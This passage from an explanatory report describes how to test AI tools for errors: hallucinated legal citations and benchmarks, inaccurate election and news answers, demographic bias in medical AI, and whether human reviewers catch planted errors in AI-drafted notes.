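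A correction can also remove the obvious errors and leave the substantive ones. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware, the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations. The opposing lawyer admitted revising the brief with AI and filed a corrected version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The cases were real, so checking only that they existed would not have caught the errors in either version.

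These questions check what an AI tool wrote, so they cannot show what it left out. Hicks describes research by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or conceded points unnecessarily. They also relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A reviewer can catch those decisions with a citator, but has to know the client's case to notice a missing argument.

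### Tests of legal research tools

Many legal tools use retrieval to avoid inventing cases. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested leading products of this kind from 2024. The products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 alone, but still did so in 17% to 33% of their answers. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

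Retrieval mostly helps with the first of the four questions, because the documents come from a collection of real cases. But Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, the researchers' own summary, notes that errors can enter at any step of the process. A search can return a case that uses similar words but comes from another state, or one a higher court has since overturned. The model can also misread a relevant case, for example by attributing a dissenting judge's view to the majority. Either way, the answer cites a real case, which may make readers less likely to suspect an error.

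Those products are now more than two years old. A current test, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, gives AI systems 120 legal tasks across 24 practice areas. In one sample task, the system reviews a company's contracts before an acquisition and reports which clauses a change of ownership would trigger. Three AI judges grade the work against a list of criteria. The work earns credit from a judge only if that judge finds that it meets every criterion, and it earns nothing if it contains a material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. The table shows selected systems at their maximum effort setting.

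| System | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3 meets the largest share of criteria of any leading system, but averages more than one material hallucination per task and ranks tenth. A buyer who compared systems only on the criteria they met would probably choose the one whose work needs the most correction.

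OpenAI's Astra for Law, the top system, makes about four material hallucinations in total across the 120 tasks, so they explain very little of its low score. It loses most of its credit by missing criteria. If a task had 27 independent criteria and the system met each one 94.4% of the time, it would meet all 27 only about 21% of the time. A lawyer who uses it would therefore need to look harder for gaps and weak analysis than for invented facts.

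The hallucination check compares the work with the documents supplied for each task, so it doesn't measure how often a system misdescribes cases that it finds for itself. The result therefore does not mean that hallucinated case law has almost disappeared. The rates also can't be compared directly with the 17% to 33% from the earlier study, which counted answers to research questions. Harvey helped design the new scoring after its studies with legal professionals showed that hallucinations strongly affected which drafts the professionals preferred.

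### News

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test of AI news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 responses from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%, and major accuracy problems, including outdated information, in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its responses, more than twice the rate of any other assistant.

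An answer with sourcing problems can still be true. If a chatbot correctly reports a minister's resignation but links to an article that never mentions it, the answer fails the second question, and the reader has to find another source. An answer can also pass the first two questions and fail the third if the linked article was accurate when it appeared but is now out of date.

In a test Forum AI published in May 2026, nearly 36% of chatbot answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on various news topics. This test and the broadcasters' test used different questions, products and definitions of an error, so the gap between 36% and the broadcasters' 20% is not evidence that chatbots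 got worse.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). NewsGuard builds its prompts around stories it knows to be false, so the error rate for ordinary questions could be much lower, as with the medical tests that planted falsehoods.

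### Elections

AI answers about how to vote often fail the third and fourth checks. Deadlines and postal voting rules differ between US states and counties and can change with each election. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) warns that a chatbot can cause someone to miss a deadline by giving a date from the wrong year or state.

Before the November 2026 midterms, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by the US broadcaster NPR. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for instance into going to vote on the wrong day.

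Error rates for individual chatbots differed widely from the average. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If each of the seven chatbots received the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted it could have lost the chance to register.

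According to the NPR report *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), Anthropic replied that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on Claude's website. OpenAI also disputed parts of the findings, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. NPR also ran its own test, in which four of five chatbots listed candidates to vote for when pressed. No source can show voters that such a recommendation is correct, though they can check a candidate's record against public sources.

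An earlier test also found large differences between products. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in June for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. They asked each model 150 ordinary voting questions in English, divided among ten states. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The other four scored between 61% and 66%, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 64%. All six did worse in Spanish.

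Across the six models, 12% of the English answers were outdated or inaccurate. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late. De la Fuente and colleagues treat only this 12% as potentially misleading, but another 16% were incomplete or unclear, a category their own grading guide defines as answers that could lead a voter to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a wasted trip. By that standard, closer to 29% of the answers were risky.

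These figures probably overstate the national error rate. De la Fuente and colleagues chose some states because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which makes outdated answers more likely. They also asked each question only once and tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, so the answers may differ from what ordinary users see. Anthropic raised a similar objection to the October test, and this limitation makes Claude's low scores in both tests less certain. The models did much better when a question contained a false claim about elections. None endorsed such claims more than 4% of the time in English.

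The number and type of links in an answer were not clearly related to its accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Gemini performed about equally well but cited very different numbers and kinds of sources. A long list of links is therefore a poor reason to trust an answer, though a link to the right official page is still useful. A voter who finds the page for the coming election on the state's election website can usually answer all four questions in a few minutes. In tests from late 2025 and early 2026, chatbots directed voters to those sites less than half the time, according to the States United Democracy Center.

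Companies can also give their models better information. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* that ChatGPT now draws on voting data from Democracy Works, which compiles voting rules with state and local officials and monitors changes. This should reduce errors about dates and places. The October test does not show whether it did, because the published error rate covers the whole month and does not separate answers given before and after the change.

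## Testing for unequal errors between groups

All six chatbots in the June voting test did worse in Spanish than in English, so the English error rates understated the risk to Spanish speakers. A medical tool can also work less well for some groups of patients, and a hospital that measures only average accuracy may never notice. No single comparison between groups detects every kind of bias.

### How bias gets into a tool

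Developers often train a tool to predict something that is easy to measure instead of what they want to know. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that US health systems used to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the program predicted costs.

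At the hospital in the study, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients on average (1.90 compared with 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 a year compared with $7,540). Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the low spending to unequal access to care. Even a program that predicted costs perfectly would therefore have underestimated Black patients' needs. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

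The study covers one program at one hospital, though Obermeyer and colleagues consider the program typical of a type that, by industry estimates, assesses about 200 million Americans a year. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* points out that an algorithm can have this fault even if it does not use race. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a similar problem in a model that used colon cancer screening and sinusitis to predict strokes. These predictors mainly reflect how often someone sees a doctor, so the model may work less well for people who rarely do.

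A model can also make more errors on a group when its training data contains too few examples of that group. Training usually reduces the average error, and a small group has little effect on the average. Suppose 5% of the images used to train a scan reader come from one group. If the error rate for that group rose from 10% to 30%, the overall rate would rise by only one percentage point. Gaps between groups can be larger than in this example. Some commercial programs that classified faces by gender made errors on fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, as Young and Matthews (2026) recount in *EQUITRIAGE*, a study of AI in emergency departments.

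Faulty measurements can also introduce bias. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin, and the FDA acknowledges that the device's accuracy differs between people with lighter and darker skin. These errors make doctors more likely to miss low oxygen in patients with dark skin, according to the respiratory care magazine RT. Researchers first reported the problem nearly 40 years ago (Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*). In 2013 the FDA recommended that manufacturers test at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin, according to MedTech Dive. Only 25% of clearance summaries since then mention testing on diverse skin tones. In January 2025 the agency proposed that each of several skin-tone groups make up at least a quarter of the participants.

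An AI tool that uses oximeter readings will inherit their errors. Suppose a patient's true oxygen saturation is 88% but the oximeter reads 92%, and the tool rates her as less urgent than she is. A reviewer who checks its decision against her chart will find nothing wrong, because the chart also shows 92%. Only a better measurement, such as a blood test, would expose the mistake.

Language models can also learn stereotypes from text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites research in which half of White medical trainees believed false claims about how Black people's bodies differ from White people's. The trainees who believed these claims rated a Black patient's pain lower. Commercial chatbots repeated some debunked racial claims about medicine in 2023. Other research suggests that clinicians attribute women's pain to psychological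 causes more often than men's. An AI scribe trained on text that reflects this habit might well add "due to anxiety" to a note about a woman's chest tightness.

### Changing only the patient's identity

A tester can look for stereotypes by giving a model the same case several times and changing only the patient's background. In a test published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real, and repeated each case with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models produced over 1.7 million responses, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution.

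The models recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and no further testing more often for low-income ones. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment if a case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that LGBTQIA+ groups were recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as other groups. A sevenfold difference could mean 7% compared with 1%, or 70% compared with 10%, which would have very different consequences in a clinic.

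Omar and colleagues later found that GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o in this respect. But results for other complaints are less consistent. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 100 invented cases of digestive problems. Compared with stating no identity, calling the patient a Black transgender woman multiplied the odds of a mental health referral by 1.5, which would raise a referral rate of 20% to about 27%. Calling the patient Black and homeless multiplied the odds by 1.63.

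For dizziness, the bias went in the opposite direction. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, asked 12 models five questions about each of 100 cases and collected 2.04 million responses. The models were 12.2 percentage points less likely to refer Black transgender women to mental health services than patients with no stated identity, and 9.1 points less likely to refer Black homeless patients. They were also four points more likely to recommend brain imaging for low-income patients, whereas Omar, Soffer and colleagues had found that models recommended advanced imaging less often for that group. A hospital therefore can't assume that a bias found in one kind of case will have the same direction in another.

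The two later studies compared each labelled patient with an unlabelled one. Doctors seldom mention income or gender identity in a note about dizziness unless they think it matters, so a model may respond partly to the presence of a label, whatever the label says. Comparing two labels, such as "low-income" and "high-income", would avoid this problem.

### Newer tests disagree about race and sex

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews tested five models on triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. They took 9,346 cases from the records of a Boston hospital and made a second version of each with the patient's gender and first name changed. The models gave the two versions different urgency ratings in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs.

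A model that often changes its answer doesn't necessarily favour one sex. Nemotron-3-Super changed its answer most often, but it gave the man the less urgent rating only slightly more often than the woman. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man, and Gemini-3-Flash 1.34 times as often. These two models' mistakes would affect women more and could make them wait longer for care.

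The same researchers, Young and Matthews, found little bias in their November study of pain. They gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, short cases that varied the patient's race and sex, either stated directly or implied by a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to offer an opioid. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found that none of the 1,386 differences was statistically significant. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points. When they corrected within each model separately, six differences remained significant, all favouring Black patients over White men.

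The results on opioids are less reassuring. In the first part of the study, which used six cases, the data could not rule out differences between groups of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended a strong opioid. The second part narrowed most of these possible gaps to within ten points, which could still matter to patients. The proprietary models were all small and inexpensive, and every model had to reply in a short fixed format, so the findings may not hold for the leading models or for long clinical notes.

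Several differences between the two studies could explain why they disagree. They covered different tasks, triage and pain assessment, and used mostly different models. *EQUITRIAGE* also had far more cases, which makes small effects easier to detect.

Tests of other tasks also show effects that vary by product. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication. A triage study that Young and Matthews cite found that homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history caused harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. A test that varied only race and sex would have missed these effects.

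A non-significant difference can be weak evidence that a tool's errors are equal between groups. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) collected 960 responses from ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer tool. It recommended care that was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The difference was not significant, but the data were compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from about eight points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients.

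One case, a man with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, looks more alarming. ChatGPT Health failed to send him to the emergency department in four of eight responses when he was Black, but in only one of eight when he was white. With so few responses, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 28% of the time. It is more certain that the tool underestimated the urgency in 52% of its responses to emergencies in the main test. That error rate would be worrying even if it were the same for every group.

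### How to run an identity-swap test

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its AI scribe writes "anxiety" more often for women with chest tightness than for men. A tester prepares 400 transcripts and makes a second version of each, changing only the patient's sex, name and pronouns. The scribe drafts a note for every version. In 40 of the 400 pairs (10%), only one of the two notes mentions anxiety.

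The tester also needs a noise floor, the rate at which the answer changes when the transcript stays the same. If two drafts from the same transcript also disagree about anxiety 10% of the time, the 10% for the swapped pairs is not by itself evidence of bias. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added demographic descriptions to 150 medical exam questions, and Young and Matthews report that this changed 20.3% of the models' answers. Without a noise floor, it is hard to tell how much of that change the descriptions caused.

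The direction of the changes can still reveal bias. If the word appears only in the woman's note in 30 of the 40 pairs and only in the man's in the other 10, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.2% of the time. The scribe would be writing "anxiety" in five more notes per 100 for women than for men, and the hospital would have to decide whether that gap was acceptable.

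Using several names for each group also guards against mistaking the effect of one name for bias against a group. In the pain study, the model Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's when only the name identified the patient. Most of the gap came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. The other, Todd Walsh, received ratings much like everyone else's. If Young and Matthews had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported a bias against White men.

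The cases must also require the model to make a judgment. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included each patient's own pain rating, and the four models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of their responses. A test built from such cases would have found almost no bias because the models were mostly copying. Tessler and colleagues found the largest differences in cases where the diagnosis was unclear, so an audit should include some of those.

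A tester who makes many comparisons will also find some differences by chance. With 1,386 independent tests and the usual 5% threshold, about 69 would look significant even if no model had any bias. Young and Matthews found 25 significant differences before correction, but their comparisons were not independent, so 69 is only a rough guide. Choosing the most important outcomes in advance reduces this problem.

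The test should use the product exactly as the hospital will run it. When Young and Matthews moved Gemma 3 12B from a local computer to an online service, the share of high-dose opioid recommendations rose by about 25 percentage points. The online copy stored the model's numbers more precisely, but the software and prompt format also changed, so the cause is unclear. The differences in recommendations between identity groups did not detectably change, but a hospital would have to repeat the audit to know whether this holds for its own product.

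### How many patients to compare

Identity-swap tests cannot find every bias. Replacing "Black" with "White" in a patient's record does not correct an oximeter reading, and it would not affect a cost-prediction program that does not use race. To find such biases, a hospital has to compare the tool's decisions with patients' actual conditions, separately for each group.

Such comparisons need a lot of patients. Suppose that a hospital suspects that its scan reader detects 90% of tumours in one group and 80% in another. It wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. At the usual 5% threshold, the number of true cases it needs in each group is about

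*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two sensitivities. With 0.9 and 0.8, this gives 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 196. If 2% of the people scanned have a tumour, the hospital has to scan about 10,000 people in each group to find that many.

| Sensitivities | True cases per group | People per group at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | About 60 | About 3,000 |
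| 90% and 80% | About 200 | About 10,000 |
| 90% and 85% | About 680 | About 34,000 |

If one group makes up 5% of the hospital's patients, the hospital will have to scan 200,000 people to include 10,000 from that group. Few hospitals can do this alone. Several could pool their results, or a hospital could take 200 confirmed tumours per group from its archive, since sensitivity depends only on people who have the disease. But an archive contains only the tumours that doctors eventually found. If doctors missed more tumours in one group, the tool's sensitivity for that group could look better than it is.

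An audit also has to check combinations of groups. A tool might work equally well for men and women, and for Black and White patients overall, and still miss more tumours in Black women. Each combination needs its own 200 or so cases, so a hospital will probably have to focus on the combinations where it has reason to suspect a problem.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Even with enough patients, a hospital has to decide which error rates should be equal between groups. The table shows a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups, where the disease is four times as common in one group as in the other.

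| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 50 |
| True cases flagged | 180 | 45 |
| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
| Share of people flagged | 26% | 14% |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 32% |

As with the chest X-rays, a flag is less reliable where the disease is rarer. It is right 69% of the time in group A and 32% of the time in group B. If flagged patients then have a biopsy, those in group B are much more likely to go through it without having the disease.

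The hospital could ask the developer to make a flag equally likely to be correct in both groups. For 69% of group B's flags to be correct while the tool still finds 45 of the 50 cases, it could raise no more than 20 false alarms, which requires a specificity of about 98%. Without a better tool, the developer could reach 69% only by setting a higher threshold for group B. The tool would then miss more of that group's cases, so its sensitivity would no longer be equal in the two groups.

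Alexandra Chouldechova proved that when a condition is more common in one group than another, a tool cannot satisfy the main definitions of fairness at once except in special cases, such as when it makes no errors, as Young and Matthews explain in *EQUITRIAGE*. A vendor who calls a tool fair and a critic who calls it unfair can therefore both be right if they use different measures. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1's triage ratings matched later hospital admissions about equally well for men and women, even though the model tended to rate the same patient as less urgent when described as a woman.

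A tool's purpose can help a hospital choose which measure to prioritize. Equal sensitivity matters most if a missed cancer is the worst outcome, but predictive value deserves more weight if a flag leads to a risky procedure. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that allocated extra care, so they asked whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill. The same program could look fair to someone who compared its scores with patients' health care costs instead.

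### When a difference is justified

Treating groups differently is sometimes good medicine. A tool should take pregnancy into account, and *EQUITRIAGE* excluded obstetric cases and other conditions that depend on sex because changing the patient's gender would have made them nonsensical. Sickle cell disease is far more common in people of African descent, so a doctor may reasonably consider it sooner in a Black patient with unexplained pain, but this does not justify giving the patient less pain relief.

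Medical opinion about which differences are justified can also change. Doctors long used race to interpret lung function tests, but in 2023 a panel appointed by the American Thoracic Society decided that they should not, according to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*. The panel was responding to evidence that doctors were underdiagnosing lung disease in Black patients. A tool that followed the older practice would have reproduced this underdiagnosis.

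Social circumstances are harder to judge. A doctor might keep a homeless man in hospital overnight after a head injury because he has nobody to watch him. The same decision would make sense for a wealthy widow who lives alone. A tester could replace "homeless" with "has nobody to watch him tonight" and see whether the tool still recommends admission. If it does, the lack of someone to watch him may explain its decision. The tester can then say that both patients have nobody to watch them and describe only one as homeless. If the tool still treats them differently and there is no other clinical reason, it is biased.

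Tessler and colleagues found that differences between patients shrank when the cases included clearer diagnostic information. This suggests that the models used identity partly to fill gaps in the clinical information. Better notes might reduce bias, although patients with vague symptoms would still be at greater risk.

Removing the patient's identity from the record is simpler, but it can also remove useful information. In *EQUITRIAGE*, hiding the patient's name, age and gender cut Gemini-3-Flash's rate of changed answers from 11.7% to 0.5%, close to its noise floor of 0.4%, but its agreement with human triage fell by about 2%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, hiding all three removed the tendency to rate women as less urgent, but part of it returned when Young and Matthews restored the patient's age. A hospital could not simply leave age out, because it is often essential to judging how dangerous a symptom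 is.

### Are clinicians less biased?

Defenders of medical AI often reply that clinicians are biased too. There is good evidence for this, including Young and Matthews's pain study. In one group of emergency patients with similar pain scores, 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men. But clinicians are not biased in every task or place. *Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department* covers more than 30,000 visits to a hospital in Jerusalem and reports no clinically meaningful difference in how long men and women waited for triage.

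An AI tool's accuracy can also vary less between groups than the staff's. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compares nurses with two chatbots on the triage of 1,505 children. The nurses triaged 40% of children under two correctly, and 53% to 56% of those in the older age groups. ChatGPT 4o's accuracy ranged from 73% to 78% across the age groups. The other chatbot, Grok 3, also had similar accuracy across the age groups, but it was below 50% in all of them.

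Defenders add that software is easier to audit and correct. Researchers can show a model the same patient 1,000 times under different names, whereas a doctor would notice the repetition. Young and Matthews collected 58,080 responses for their pain study and spent less than $15 on the paid online models. Developers can also sometimes remove a bias once they know its cause. When Obermeyer and colleagues stopped using cost to represent need, the racial bias in predicting who needed extra care disappeared, according to a summary of *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

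Software that can be corrected may still go uncorrected. Companies often keep their algorithms secret, which makes independent audits difficult, and the history of pulse oximeters shows that a known fault can persist for decades. Some remedies also work only partly. Changing the instructions reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases in the study by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, according to UCSF. Asking models to reason step by step made matters worse for four of the five models in *EQUITRIAGE*. Because one program can serve many hospitals, an uncorrected bias can affect far more patients than one doctor's prejudice, which is a reason to keep monitoring the software after adoption.

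For a hospital, the most important comparison is between doctors with and without the tool. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US doctors a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, saw a white man, and the other half saw a Black woman reading the same script. The doctors answered four questions about the patient's care, consulted GPT-4, and could then change their answers.

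| Average score | White man | Black woman |
|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-4 | 47% | 63% |
| After GPT-4 | 65% | 80% |
| Improvement | 18 points | 18 points |

The improvements were almost identical, with no statistical evidence that they depended on which patient the doctors saw (*p* = 0.88). Goh and colleagues conclude that AI improved the doctors' decisions without introducing or worsening bias. But with only 25 doctors in each group, each answering four questions, the trial could have missed a moderate difference.

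The trial also could not show whether AI reduces bias against Black women, because the doctors gave more accurate answers for the Black woman from the start. Their accuracy was 16 points higher for her before they used GPT-4 and 15 points higher afterward. An earlier study with the same videos had found bias in doctors' answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors in their trial may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching, or that bias may vary between studies.

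For the first two questions, every doctor saw the same prepared answer from GPT-4, whichever patient was in the video. Those questions could test whether doctors used the same advice equally well for both patients, but not whether GPT-4 would have given different advice for each patient. Goh and colleagues checked that separately and found that its suggestions stayed similar when they changed the patient's stated race or gender. But when they repeated the prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of sending the patient to the emergency department.

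## Testing whether human review catches the errors

Hospitals, courts and vendors mostly rely on a qualified person to check AI output before anyone acts on it. A doctor who read ChatGPT's advice to book a stress test, for example, could still have sent the patient to the emergency department. But AHRQ, a US government agency for health care research, warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers of AI output. *From authoring to editing* points out that this safeguard works for AI scribes only if clinicians can spot the errors and actually do the review. Studies of scribes have mostly measured time and workload rather than either of these.

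### How to run an error-detection test

A hospital can test its reviewers by planting errors in AI-drafted notes. Staff first check a set of drafts against the transcripts and correct them. They then insert a single error into some of the notes, such as a wrong dose or a relative's operation recorded as the patient's. Reviewers edit the whole set as they normally would, without knowing which notes contain an error. The hospital records how many planted errors the reviewers correct, how many error-free notes they flag, and how long they take.

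The test needs sound notes as well because a reviewer who flagged every note would catch every error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, used language models to review notes, some with a fact removed. Two of their designs flagged 40% to 42% of the incomplete notes, but also 32% of the complete ones.

Suppose a hospital compares two ways of reviewing 100 notes, 40 of which contain a planted major error.

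| | Reading the note | Checking it against the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors corrected | 14 of 40 (35%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Sound notes wrongly flagged | 3 of 60 (5%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Time per note | 1 minute | 3 minutes |

To predict what will happen in ordinary use, the hospital also needs to know how often real drafts are wrong:

errors left = draft errors × (1 − detection rate) + errors the reviewer introduces.

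If one real draft in ten has a major error and reviewers introduce none, reading leaves 65 errors in every 1,000 notes and checking leaves 30. Checking takes 33 more hours than reading, or nearly an hour for each extra error removed. These estimates are rough because 14 detections out of 40 are consistent with a true detection rate from about 22% to 50%.

Omissions are harder to plant than false statements. About a third of the facts in Fox and colleagues' notes appeared in more than one place, and 44% of the attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed the researchers' checks. If a tester deletes only one mention of an allergy, a reviewer who doesn't correct the note may have seen the other mention.

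A planted-error test probably overstates how well reviewers catch errors in practice. Real errors are rarer, and someone who has just signed 30 sound notes may read the next one less carefully. Reviewers may also try harder when they know researchers are watching. Planting a few errors in everyday work would be more realistic, but the hospital would need a foolproof way to remove them before they reached a patient's record.

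### What reviewers miss

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20, so one unusually obscure mistake does not explain the poor result. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

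Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements. This is surprising because *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

Unless researchers plant errors, they can't easily tell what reviewers have missed. *One note in three* (2026) cites a vendor's preprint in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-generated notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes, or the software may have raised many false alarms.

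Review has worked much better in some studies. In notes produced by speech recognition, it reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*. But speech recognition errors often look out of place, whereas a language model's mistakes usually read smoothly. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the passage, and the least experienced left it in. One error is too few to estimate a detection rate, and a doctor who knows the case can easily check whether a splint was applied.

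Counting edits is a poor way to test whether doctors catch errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in AI drafts and left 14.9% of drafts untouched. An untouched draft may have been perfect, or the doctor may not have read it. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed, and some of that variation must reflect writing preferences.

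Time is an obstacle to human review. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. People corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and those who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer.

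### How strong is automation bias?

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a way to measure how often people follow wrong advice. Researchers record each person's judgement before showing them the advice, then count how often people switch from a correct answer to an incorrect one.

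Dratsch and colleagues found a very large effect among 27 radiologists who rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the results.

| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
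|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. However, the product was imaginary, and the radiologists had been given ten good reasons to trust it. Automated readings have also misled doctors in ways that affected treatment. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners in 10%.

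Other experiments have found a weaker effect or none. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers paid to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and those workers had little reason to check the advice. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks similar to their own work. A hospital therefore should not use results from online workers to estimate how many errors its staff will catch, and if it is buying an AI scribe, it should not use results from mammogram studies either.

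### Wrong advice from AI and from other sources

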